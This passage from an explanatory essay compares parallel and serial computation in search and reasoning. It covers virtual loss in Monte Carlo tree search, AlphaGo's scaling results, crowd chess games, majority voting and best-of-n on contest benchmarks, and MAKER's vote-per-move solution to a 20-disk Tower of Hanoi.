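The next simulation goes to A. The one after that should depend on its result, so the simulations form a chain. If three workers start at the same moment, they all read the same table and choose A. If they also agree at every later level, they all evaluate the same position. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) uses a similar three-worker case to show how parallel search fails.

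The usual remedy is called virtual loss. When a worker passes through a move, the program records some losses for it, then replaces them with the real result when the simulation ends. AlphaGo recorded three losses each time. In the example, A then has 7 wins in 13 visits and its selection score drops to 0.69, so the second worker goes to C. C then gets three virtual losses too, so the third worker goes to B.

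Virtual loss keeps the workers on different positions, but some of that work is less useful. In this example, a program running one simulation at a time would have chosen A again for its second simulation whether the first was a win or a loss. It would also have chosen A for the third unless the first two had both been losses. The parallel version used two of its three simulations on moves that looked worse, because it had to choose them before the first result came in. With more workers, more simulations start from out-of-date information.

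Workers can also search separate trees. In root parallelization, each worker builds its own tree, and the program combines their statistics at the end. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) points out that these trees are all the same size and, on average, identical. Adding workers makes the final estimate more reliable, as in a majority vote, but doesn't make any single tree deeper. In leaf parallelization, several workers evaluate the same position, and *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) describes how the main process waits for all of them to finish. This reduces noise when evaluations are random, but it doesn't help with a value network that returns the same answer each time it evaluates the same position. The choice between shared and separate trees also arises when the branches are a language model's reasoning steps instead of moves.

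### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

AlphaGo used a shared tree with virtual loss. In the distributed version, one master machine kept the whole tree and selected the moves, while other machines evaluated positions. Silver and colleagues measured both versions with a few seconds of thinking time per move:

| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
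| Single machine | 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

On a single machine, going from one thread to two added 190 points to AlphaGo's rating, but going from 16 to 32 added only 89. The threads also needed enough GPUs to evaluate their positions. With 40 threads and one GPU, AlphaGo rated 2,181, slightly below its rating with one thread and eight GPUs. The distributed version with 176 GPUs, 22 times as many as the single machine, rated 250 points higher and won 77% of the games between them. Another 104 GPUs added only 28 points.

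Silver and colleagues did not give the single machine 22 times as long to search, so their results don't separate the loss from searching in parallel from the ordinary diminishing returns of searching more. Those returns can diminish steeply. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one chess network's rating rises from 1,658 Elo without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase accounts for only 137 points of that gain. The program evaluated sixteen positions at a time in its largest searches and four at a time in searches a tenth as large, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of searching more either.

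The distributed version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Its networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, were much better at selecting moves to examine and estimating who was winning.

### Training in place of search

If better networks need less search, a developer can use more compute for training and less for search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes for different lengths of time, and varied how much some of them searched before each move. On a 9×9 board, using ten times as much compute for training reduced the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor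 of about fifteen. For a network of fixed size, this would mean searching 10 positions per move instead of 150. Further training cannot reduce the search once it is down to a single position.

A developer trains a network once, but the program has to search again on every move. If the program plays millions of games, the compute needed for ten times as much training is therefore small compared with the compute saved by cutting every search to a fifteenth. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

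Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, because the player with more compute would draw two-thirds of the numbers. That would be best-of-*n* with a perfect verifier, which needs no serial reasoning. Jones allowed that the similarity might be a coincidence, and the win rate alone doesn't show that Hex programs work this way.

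Training moves most of the serial work to before the game, because a network learns through a long series of updates, each of which starts from the last. Liu and colleagues listed this among the ways around their theorem on sequential decisions.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, trains its network on games in which the network and a tree search choose the moves together. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the policy part of the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. The trained network can then estimate, in one forward pass, which moves a search of many simulations would visit most. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network with only 15 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search.

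Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose chess moves without search, and it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) also reports a tournament against other programs, rated on a separate scale, in which the transformer was rated 2,299. Leela was rated 2,292 or 2,418 without search, depending on which part of its network chose the moves. Searching with only 400 simulations per move raised its rating to 2,858, a gain of more than 400 points.

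*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives one reason why a network trained to imitate a search plays worse than the search itself. The training games come from a player that searches. When the network plays without search, it chooses different moves and reaches positions that were rare in those games, so it has had less training on them. Training the network on games it plays without search can reduce this problem.

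The strongest chess engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that one widely used rating list had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on 19 April 2026, both with search. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a newer network that plays strongly even without search. Leela combined this network with tree search and won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also competed. Developers have thus used much of the progress in training to improve search rather than replace it.

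### Games against crowds

In 1999 Kasparov played an internet game against a World Team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even without a majority. Four young players recommended moves, and team members argued about them on a forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

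Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player, faced more than 143,000 people in a similar game in 2025. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so standard openings were little help. LatestLY (2025) reports that the crowd voted on every move, that each side had 24 hours per move, and that the host, Chess.com, had predicted an easy win for Carlsen. The game ended in a draw after six and a half weeks, when the crowd forced the same position for a third time. This crowd had advisers too, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025).

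A vote among players, like a vote among chains of thought, removes scattered mistakes if each voter is more likely than not to be right. But suppose a bad move looks attractive, and only 5% of the voters can follow the ten-move line that exposes its flaw. The crowd will play the bad move, even if a million more voters with the same abilities join.

Discussion can change this, because someone in the 5% can post the ten-move line, and many people who would never have found it can check it one move at a time. The team then benefits from its deepest thinker, as long as others notice the post before the vote closes. Both crowds had advisers to help with this, so it is hard to know how much of their strength came from voting. The voters in 2025 also had as long to think about each move as Carlsen did, so we can learn little from that game about whether many people thinking briefly can match one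 person thinking for a long time.

Paul mentions three other crowd games in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024, and Carlsen beat a team from Norway in 2014 but drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Including the 1999 and 2025 games, the crowds lost three of the five games and drew two.

In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS quotes Carlsen as saying that the crowd in the 2025 game played "very, very sound chess" but perhaps not "the most enterprising options". This description fits a team that avoids blunders. Groups of language models may also avoid them. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), a single model made nine blunders that each lost the equivalent of four pawns or more, while a collective made none in the paired games.

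Voting on one move at a time also makes it hard to stick to a long plan. A sacrifice may work only if the team follows it with the right ten moves, and each of those moves must win its own vote. If each vote has a 90% chance of keeping to the plan, the team has only a 35% chance of completing it.

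## Contest mathematics and programming: sampling, voting and selecting

The chess crowds had to vote on every move. When a language model attempts a contest problem, each attempt is a complete solution, so a vote or a verifier has to choose only once. Most experiments with this approach use mathematics or programming problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 questions a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems and counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests.

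### Coverage of one problem and of many

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, therefore gives about 95%.

As a rule of thumb, 95% coverage takes about 3/*p* attempts. If the model's success rate is 0.1% instead, it needs about 3,000.

Coverage of a whole benchmark is the average of this formula over its problems, and it grows much more slowly. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that applying the formula to the average success rate gives too high a figure. Here is a benchmark of four problems:

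| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average: 14% | 36% | 61% | 85% |

If all four problems had a success rate of 14%, ten attempts would give 78% coverage and a hundred would give almost 100%. Because their success rates differ, each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 24 points of coverage. The extra attempts are wasted on the easy problem and have barely begun to help with the hardest.

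Roberts and colleagues used this mathematics to work out how large a model should be. With a fixed amount of compute for answering, a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts. They fitted their formulas to 106 small models on eight simple tasks and found that the best choice was a smaller model trained on far more text than under the usual rule. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a smaller model, at least in coverage, but turning coverage into correct answers requires a way to choose among the attempts.

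### What a vote converges on

Majority voting needs no verifier, and the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts, one wrong answer in 20%, and scatters the rest over many other answers. With 64 attempts, the right answer gets more votes than that wrong answer about 87% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. With 1,000 attempts, it does so almost every time.

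If we swap the two figures, the right answer wins the vote only about 13% of the time with 64 attempts, and almost never with 1,000. Coverage with 64 attempts is still over 99.9%, so the right answer is nearly always among the attempts but usually loses the vote.

In general, let *q*₁ be the probability of the model's most common answer and *q*₂ that of the runner-up. The chance that the runner-up has at least as many votes after *n* attempts is no more than

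e^(−*n*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)²/2)

This bound falls quickly as *n* grows, but halving the gap between the two answers quadruples the number of attempts a vote needs. A vote converges on the model's most common answer, and the bound is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, plotted accuracy against the number of attempts for individual questions, using four models and seven datasets. Most questions followed one of four patterns: the model was always right, always wrong, right more often with more attempts, or right less often with more attempts. A benchmark's average usually rises because gains on some questions outweigh losses on others.

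Maximising average accuracy across a benchmark also takes many more attempts than reaching the best accuracy on a typical question. When Qwen3-4B used voting on AIME 2025, the average question needed 18% of the attempts required to maximise the benchmark average. Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor to set the number of attempts for each question in advance. This more than halved the time and memory needed and changed accuracy by less than 2%.

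### How verifier errors limit best-of-*n*

A verifier can rescue a right answer that the model rarely gives, but its own errors then set a ceiling. Suppose it accepts a fraction *t* of right solutions and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the solutions it accepts. With enough attempts, the chance that the pick is right approaches

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* is 1% and the verifier accepts every right solution and 1% of wrong ones, the ceiling is about 50%. Three hundred attempts give 95% coverage, but about half of the accepted solutions are wrong, and drawing a million more doesn't change that proportion. Cutting the false acceptances to 0.1% raises the ceiling to 91%. On a harder problem with a success rate of 0.1%, the original verifier's ceiling is only 9%.

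Extra attempts can do harm when a system selects the attempt that its verifier scores highest. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 contains a mistake that the verifier misses and scores higher than any correct solution. A batch of 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of including such an attempt, but a batch of 100,000 almost certainly includes one, and the system will then choose it.

Formal proofs largely avoid this problem. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts only valid proofs, so best-of-*n* can achieve the full coverage. For programs, the ceiling depends on how thorough the tests are. When another language model compares the candidates, it also uses part of the budget. *BOSS* (2026) points out that under a fixed token limit, tokens used for new attempts are not available for comparing existing ones, and every comparison has to include the problem and the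 evidence for each candidate.

### From short chains to search over steps

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting over chains of thought in 2022 under the name self-consistency. People still use it, but each vote may now come from a chain of tens of thousands of tokens, and some versions weight the votes by the model's confidence. In 2024 Brown and colleagues studied how coverage grows with repeated sampling. Researchers such as Roberts and colleagues have since taken that growth into account when deciding how to train a model.

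Researchers also applied tree search and beam search to reasoning steps. Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, a form of tree search, in 2023. In 2024 Snell and colleagues tested beam search guided by a model that scores each step, and found that the best way to use a given amount of compute depends on the question's difficulty.

A small calculation shows why scoring steps can help so much. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so four attempts give a 0.4% chance that at least one is correct. If the system instead generates the same number of steps by trying four versions of each, and a perfect scorer keeps the best, at least one version of each step is right with probability 15/16. The whole solution then succeeds with probability (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%. If the scorer discards the right version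 5% of the time at each step, success falls to 31%.

Beam search greatly reduces the amount of work here but does not reduce the serial depth. It also needs a scorer that can identify good steps, which is often hard to build.

Reasoning models have taken over much of this role. Developers train them to try an approach, check it and backtrack within a single long chain. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as Tree of Thoughts as inapplicable to these models for that reason. However, researchers still work on explicit tree search. The method in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) explores widely at first, then concentrates on extending its best branches as its tokens run out.

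### Skipping the thinking phase

A reasoning model usually writes a long thinking section, followed by a shorter solution. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested whether many solutions without the thinking section could match one with it. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. To skip the thinking, they filled that section with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let the model continue.

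Ma and colleagues found that the model did about as well without thinking as with it on two sets of theorem-proving problems, using less than a third as many tokens. On the other five benchmarks, it did worse without thinking when given a single attempt, but its coverage caught up as the number of attempts grew. When Lean was used to select among the proofs, parallel attempts without thinking matched ordinary thinking with a quarter of the tokens and in a seventh of the time, measured by the length of the longest attempt.

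Without a perfect verifier, much of the coverage went to waste. These are the results for attempts without thinking, with a limit of 3,500 tokens on AIME and 2,400 on AMC, an easier contest:

| Benchmark | Coverage | Majority vote | Most confident attempt | Vote weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
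| AMC 2023 | 95.0% | 77.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |

On a set of olympiad problems, however, selecting by confidence gave 55.8% accuracy in a ninth of the time that full thinking took to reach 54.1%.

This is good evidence that some long chains are longer than necessary, but weaker evidence that width can replace depth in general. Even without a thinking section, the model still produces a chain of thought as it writes out its solution step by step. Across the benchmarks, skipping the thinking cut the number of tokens by a factor of two to five. The model had also been trained on the long chains of a stronger model. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, without that training, did much worse on AIME and LiveCodeBench even with many attempts. As with the chess networks, serial work during training may have reduced the amount needed afterwards.

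Some of the comparisons also put thinking at a disadvantage. When Ma and colleagues gave both methods the same small token budget, they cut the thinking off partway and made the model answer. On AMC with 700 tokens, which is often too few to finish thinking, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. *AdaptThink* (2025) finds that skipping thinking works about as well on relatively easy problems, and trains a model to decide when to think.

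### Base models and their reasoning-trained versions

Researchers also dispute what reasoning training adds. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models had higher coverage when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts.

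For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 30%. With 300 attempts, the base model's coverage is about 98%, while the trained model's levels off at 50%.

Lucky guesses could also produce this pattern. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest questions. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered correctly. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is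 very unlikely.

A model trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had better coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training can add new reasoning patterns, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested mostly made existing ones more frequent.

Later work supports part of this conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but the problems weren't very hard for it, as a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. The paper also finds that training for long enough can add modest reasoning ability. In one case, 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

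*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a different result for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their trained versions stayed clearly ahead of the base versions as the number of attempts rose. But the test stopped at 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues generally saw base models catch up only after more than that, so the result doesn't settle the question.

The dispute matters less to the trade between width and depth than it may seem to. In their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues let both the base model and the trained version write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The correct base-model solutions they examined for the hardest AIME questions tended to be long chains in which the model reconsidered its own work. Drawing many samples made up for missing training, but the successful samples still used a lot of serial reasoning.

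### Eight attempts in parallel or in sequence

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison at Google DeepMind. They tested Qwen3 models, Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Gemini 2.5, with no separate limit on thinking. In parallel sampling, the model solved each problem several times independently. In sequential sampling, it gave up to eight solutions in turn, seeing either its last solution or all its earlier ones. Between rounds, they prompted it either with "Please re-answer" or to find and fix problems in its previous response.

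On AIME 2025, parallel sampling with a majority vote beat sequential sampling, most clearly for the Qwen models. Asking a model to find its own mistakes worked worse than asking it to answer again, and sometimes lowered accuracy from round to round. Parallel sampling also did better on 167 LiveCodeBench problems, where the system picked the program that passed the most tests. The tests were each problem's public examples and others that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written.

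This is surprising because a model that sees its earlier solutions could, in theory, ignore them and start again, so sequential sampling should be able to do at least as well. Gu and colleagues tested three explanations.

The first possible explanation was that parallel sampling benefits from combining its answers, while sequential sampling takes only the last one. The researchers therefore applied the same voting or selection to the sequential answers. In programming, this narrowed the gap between the two methods but didn't close it. Part of the improvement came from recovering correct solutions that the model had later spoiled. With perfect selection on AIME, the gap remained or grew.

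The second was that long inputs make the models perform worse. A model given only its last solution has little extra input, yet it did worse than parallel sampling. Gu and colleagues also put irrelevant computer code before the programming problems and sampled in parallel. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of problems per attempt with 32,000 tokens of this code and 62.2% without it.

The evidence was much stronger for the remaining explanation, that seeing earlier answers discourages a model from exploring new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash thought far less when it could see previous solutions. By the later rounds it averaged under 2,000 tokens of thinking, although it could have used more. On one measure where identical texts score 1, its successive programs had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for independent ones. On an AIME question whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147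 as its seventh answer and repeated almost the same argument in its eighth.

Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B had attention patterns typical of copying, which linked each new solution to the earlier ones whether or not those were correct. They also showed the models errors from the hidden tests that decide whether a program is correct, information a programmer in a real contest wouldn't have. With this feedback, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B, but not for a smaller Qwen model.

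The same caution applies to the paper's result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 62.2% of the programming problems with one attempt and 77.8% with eight. The second figure comes from using the hidden tests to choose among the eight attempts, so it measures something close to coverage, and a system without those tests would score lower. The result also shows how much difficulty can vary within a benchmark, since eight attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of the problems if each had a 62.2% success rate.

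### A test in which sequential reasoning won

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They gave each model three, six or nine blocks of up to 4,096 tokens. The blocks were either independent attempts made in parallel or sequential steps, each continuing from the reasoning so far with an instruction to look for gaps and errors.

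The sequential version won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and narrowly lost the other. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six sequential blocks and 30.0% with six parallel ones. AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, but a gap of 14 questions is too large to attribute to chance.

The 4,096-token limit probably explains much of the sequential lead. Each parallel attempt had to finish within the limit, whereas a sequential one could continue for up to 36,864 tokens. The lead averaged about 19 points on AIME, where solutions can be very long, and under 5 points on the science questions. Other work with long parallel chains supports this explanation. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 76.6% on AIME 2025 by voting over 64 chains that averaged 17,000 tokens. Nine short chains from the larger model,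 which has about 60 times as many parameters, reached only 36.7%. The comparison is rough because the larger model was a version without a separate thinking mode.

Gu and colleagues, by contrast, let every parallel attempt run until the model stopped, and their sequential method added more answers to a finished chain. Sharma and Chopra's sequential method often gave the model its first chance to complete a long solution.

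### What "equal" and "sequential" mean

The experiments also held different things equal:

| Work | Held equal | Sequential method | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Tokens or time | One thinking chain, cut off at the limit | Parallel in most tests |
| Gu and colleagues | Number of solutions | Answering again after seeing earlier solutions | Parallel |
| Sharma and Chopra | Token limit | Continuing the earlier reasoning | Sequential |

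A comparison with equal numbers of solutions favours parallel sampling if the model thinks less in later rounds, as Gemini did, because eight parallel solutions then contain more reasoning than eight sequential ones. A comparison with equal time favours parallel sampling even more, because eight attempts on separate processors take only as long as the slowest, while eight rounds take as long as all of them combined. A comparison with equal tokens removes both advantages, but if it also forces each parallel attempt to be short, it can leave the model unable to solve the problem.

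Answering a question eight times differs from reasoning eight times as long because many systems delete the thinking between rounds and keep only the solution. The model loses its partial results and its record of the approaches it had ruled out, and it may be left copying a confident but wrong answer.

Adding "Wait" whenever a model is about to stop, as in the graph experiments, lengthens a single chain instead. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) finds that doing this a few times can raise accuracy, but Metel and colleagues describe how too many repetitions send a model into loops and make its answers worse. To prevent this, they keep only the model's first line of thought and the shortest of its later ones in memory, because flawed reasoning tends to run longer.

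*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* measures how often repeated revision gets stuck. It defines an attractor as a set of answers that a system is unlikely to leave once it gets there. Across 27 combinations of model, method and benchmark, 53.8% of runs reached an attractor within four rounds. An attractor is useful if its answer is right, but at least 7.7% of the attractors in which runs ended were wrong even though another run by the same model had found the right answer.

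The researchers then switched at random between three models, so that one could escape an attractor that had trapped another. Two of the three were weaker than the first, but the mixture reached attractors less often. Its coverage was 3.3 points higher than that of the same number of independent samples from the three models. This is the best evidence so far that repeated revision can find answers that parallel sampling misses. However, a simple mixture was more likely to abandon right answers, and its final accuracy was lower than that of the strongest model alone. Gradually returning to that model raised final accuracy by about two points on two benchmarks.

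### Width and length at a fixed budget

If neither width nor length is always better, a system with a fixed number of tokens has to choose how to divide them between more chains and longer ones. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 chains per question from small Qwen3 models and forced each chain to give an answer every 500 tokens. This let them estimate voting accuracy for many combinations of width and length without testing each one separately.

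For budgets between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, accuracy varied a great deal with how the same total was split between width and length, and increasing either did not always help. This fits with the graph experiments, though here too, forcing an answer partway may underestimate the accuracy of short chains.

The best division also depends on the model's training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that training with a fixed length limit improves accuracy within that limit but reduces the gain from reasoning beyond it. Parallel sampling might look better with such a model only because the model has learned to make less use of extra length.

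Zheng and colleagues also measured how much of a long vote is necessary. On average, the answer that eventually won first took the lead when the chains were only 31% as long as the longest would become. Their method, Parallel-Probe, stops all the chains once the leading answer has stayed the same for long enough, and drops chains that keep disagreeing with it. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over three contest benchmarks, the results were:

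| Method | Accuracy | Total tokens | Tokens generated in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chains at once, then a vote | 68.6% | 1,101,000 | 31,900 |
| One chain at a time until the vote is clear | 68.6% | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| Parallel-Probe | 68.5% | 825,000 | 21,600 |

Running one chain at a time used almost two-thirds fewer tokens, because easy questions needed few votes, but it took more than twelve times as long. The 399,000 tokens generated in sequence did not make the reasoning deeper, because each chain started from scratch and earlier chains affected only the decision to draw another. Parallel-Probe cut the time by a third, but its longest chain still averaged more than 21,000 tokens.

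These systems run 64 chains in parallel, but each chain can involve a great deal of serial reasoning. Most of the benchmark results therefore show width adding to depth, by correcting scattered mistakes or giving the model another chance to find a good approach. A test of whether width can replace depth would keep every chain short and increase the number of attempts until accuracy either matched that of long chains or clearly stopped rising. Ma and colleagues came closest to this, with up to 64 attempts. Sampling without thinking eventually matched the coverage of full thinking on every benchmark, but only the theorem-proving tests had a verifier that could identify a correct attempt whenever there was one.

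## Tower of Hanoi: long tasks split among many short-lived calls

In the contest experiments, every attempt had to solve a whole problem. A system can also split a long task into small parts and give each part to a separate call (one run of a model on one prompt). A popular test case is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

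In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers asked reasoning models to write out full solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved small towers perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, even with tokens left. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, replied that the models evidently knew the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, and failed only at carrying it out. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, thought it was more important whether systems built with language models can solve the puzzle, and said they had been able to for several generations of models. For example, a model can write a short program that prints every move.

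### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Sinha and colleagues also solve for the longest task that a model can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length of task with even odds |
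|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain looks small on a benchmark of short questions. To have an even chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model could make only about one mistake per 1.5 million moves on average.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without thinking first.

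Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes stayed in their context. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier turns with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did on turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. Errors in earlier turns no longer affected Qwen3 models trained to think before answering. For models without that training, deleting all but the most recent turns helped, and it loses nothing here because the next turn needs only the running total.

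Thinking also helped with longer turns. When they had to answer at once, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle more than six words per turn. With thinking, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100 and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether parallel sampling could match chain of thought. They had Gemma3 12B process two words per turn without writing out any steps, and took a majority vote over enough samples to use as many tokens as a chain of thought. The vote helped slightly, but accuracy stayed far below what chain of thought achieved. Even with voting, each sample had to do all the arithmetic before writing its first token.

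This was a small test with one model, and the task doesn't require much serial computation. The researchers note that a circuit of constant depth can add a list of numbers, so a transformer could in theory learn to answer without written steps. They also tried multiplying a series of 2×2 matrices, which theorists believe does require more depth. Without written steps, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices. But matrix products can be grouped in any way that keeps their order, so processors working in parallel could multiply 1,024 matrices in ten rounds, just as they can add 1,024 numbers. The models needed long chains for both tasks because of the methods they used.

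### MAKER: a new call for every move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea of deleting old turns as far as it can go. Their system, MAKER, uses a new call for every move of the 20-disk puzzle, and no call sees more than one earlier move. It works like this:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It asks for the next move and the positions that result.
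2. Several calls answer the same prompt. MAKER discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
3. It keeps drawing answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It puts the winning answer's move and positions into the prompt for the next move.

The strategy has two rules. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. With these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate thinking phase, was wrong on about 0.22% of moves in preliminary tests. At that rate, a run with only one call per move would have had almost no chance of finishing the puzzle.

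The vote works because the right answer needs only a small lead. Suppose all the wrong answers to a prompt agree with each other, which is the worst case, and that errors are independent. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the right one gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At an error rate of 0.22%, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
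|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰³ |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 42 billion | 99.998% |

MAKER completed the puzzle without error. Meyerson and colleagues had aimed for a 95% chance of success, which required a lead of at least three votes.

Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 450 times as long. At the 95% target, a lead of three is enough for nearly 5 million moves, and a lead of four for about 2 billion. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. By this formula, the 20-disk puzzle would need about 3.2 million valid answers, at a projected cost of $3,500.

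The cheapest model per token was not the cheapest to use. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, GPT-4.1 nano cost a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini but got 36% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes, at a projected cost of $41,900. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1 mini, but its higher price brought the projected cost to $9,400.

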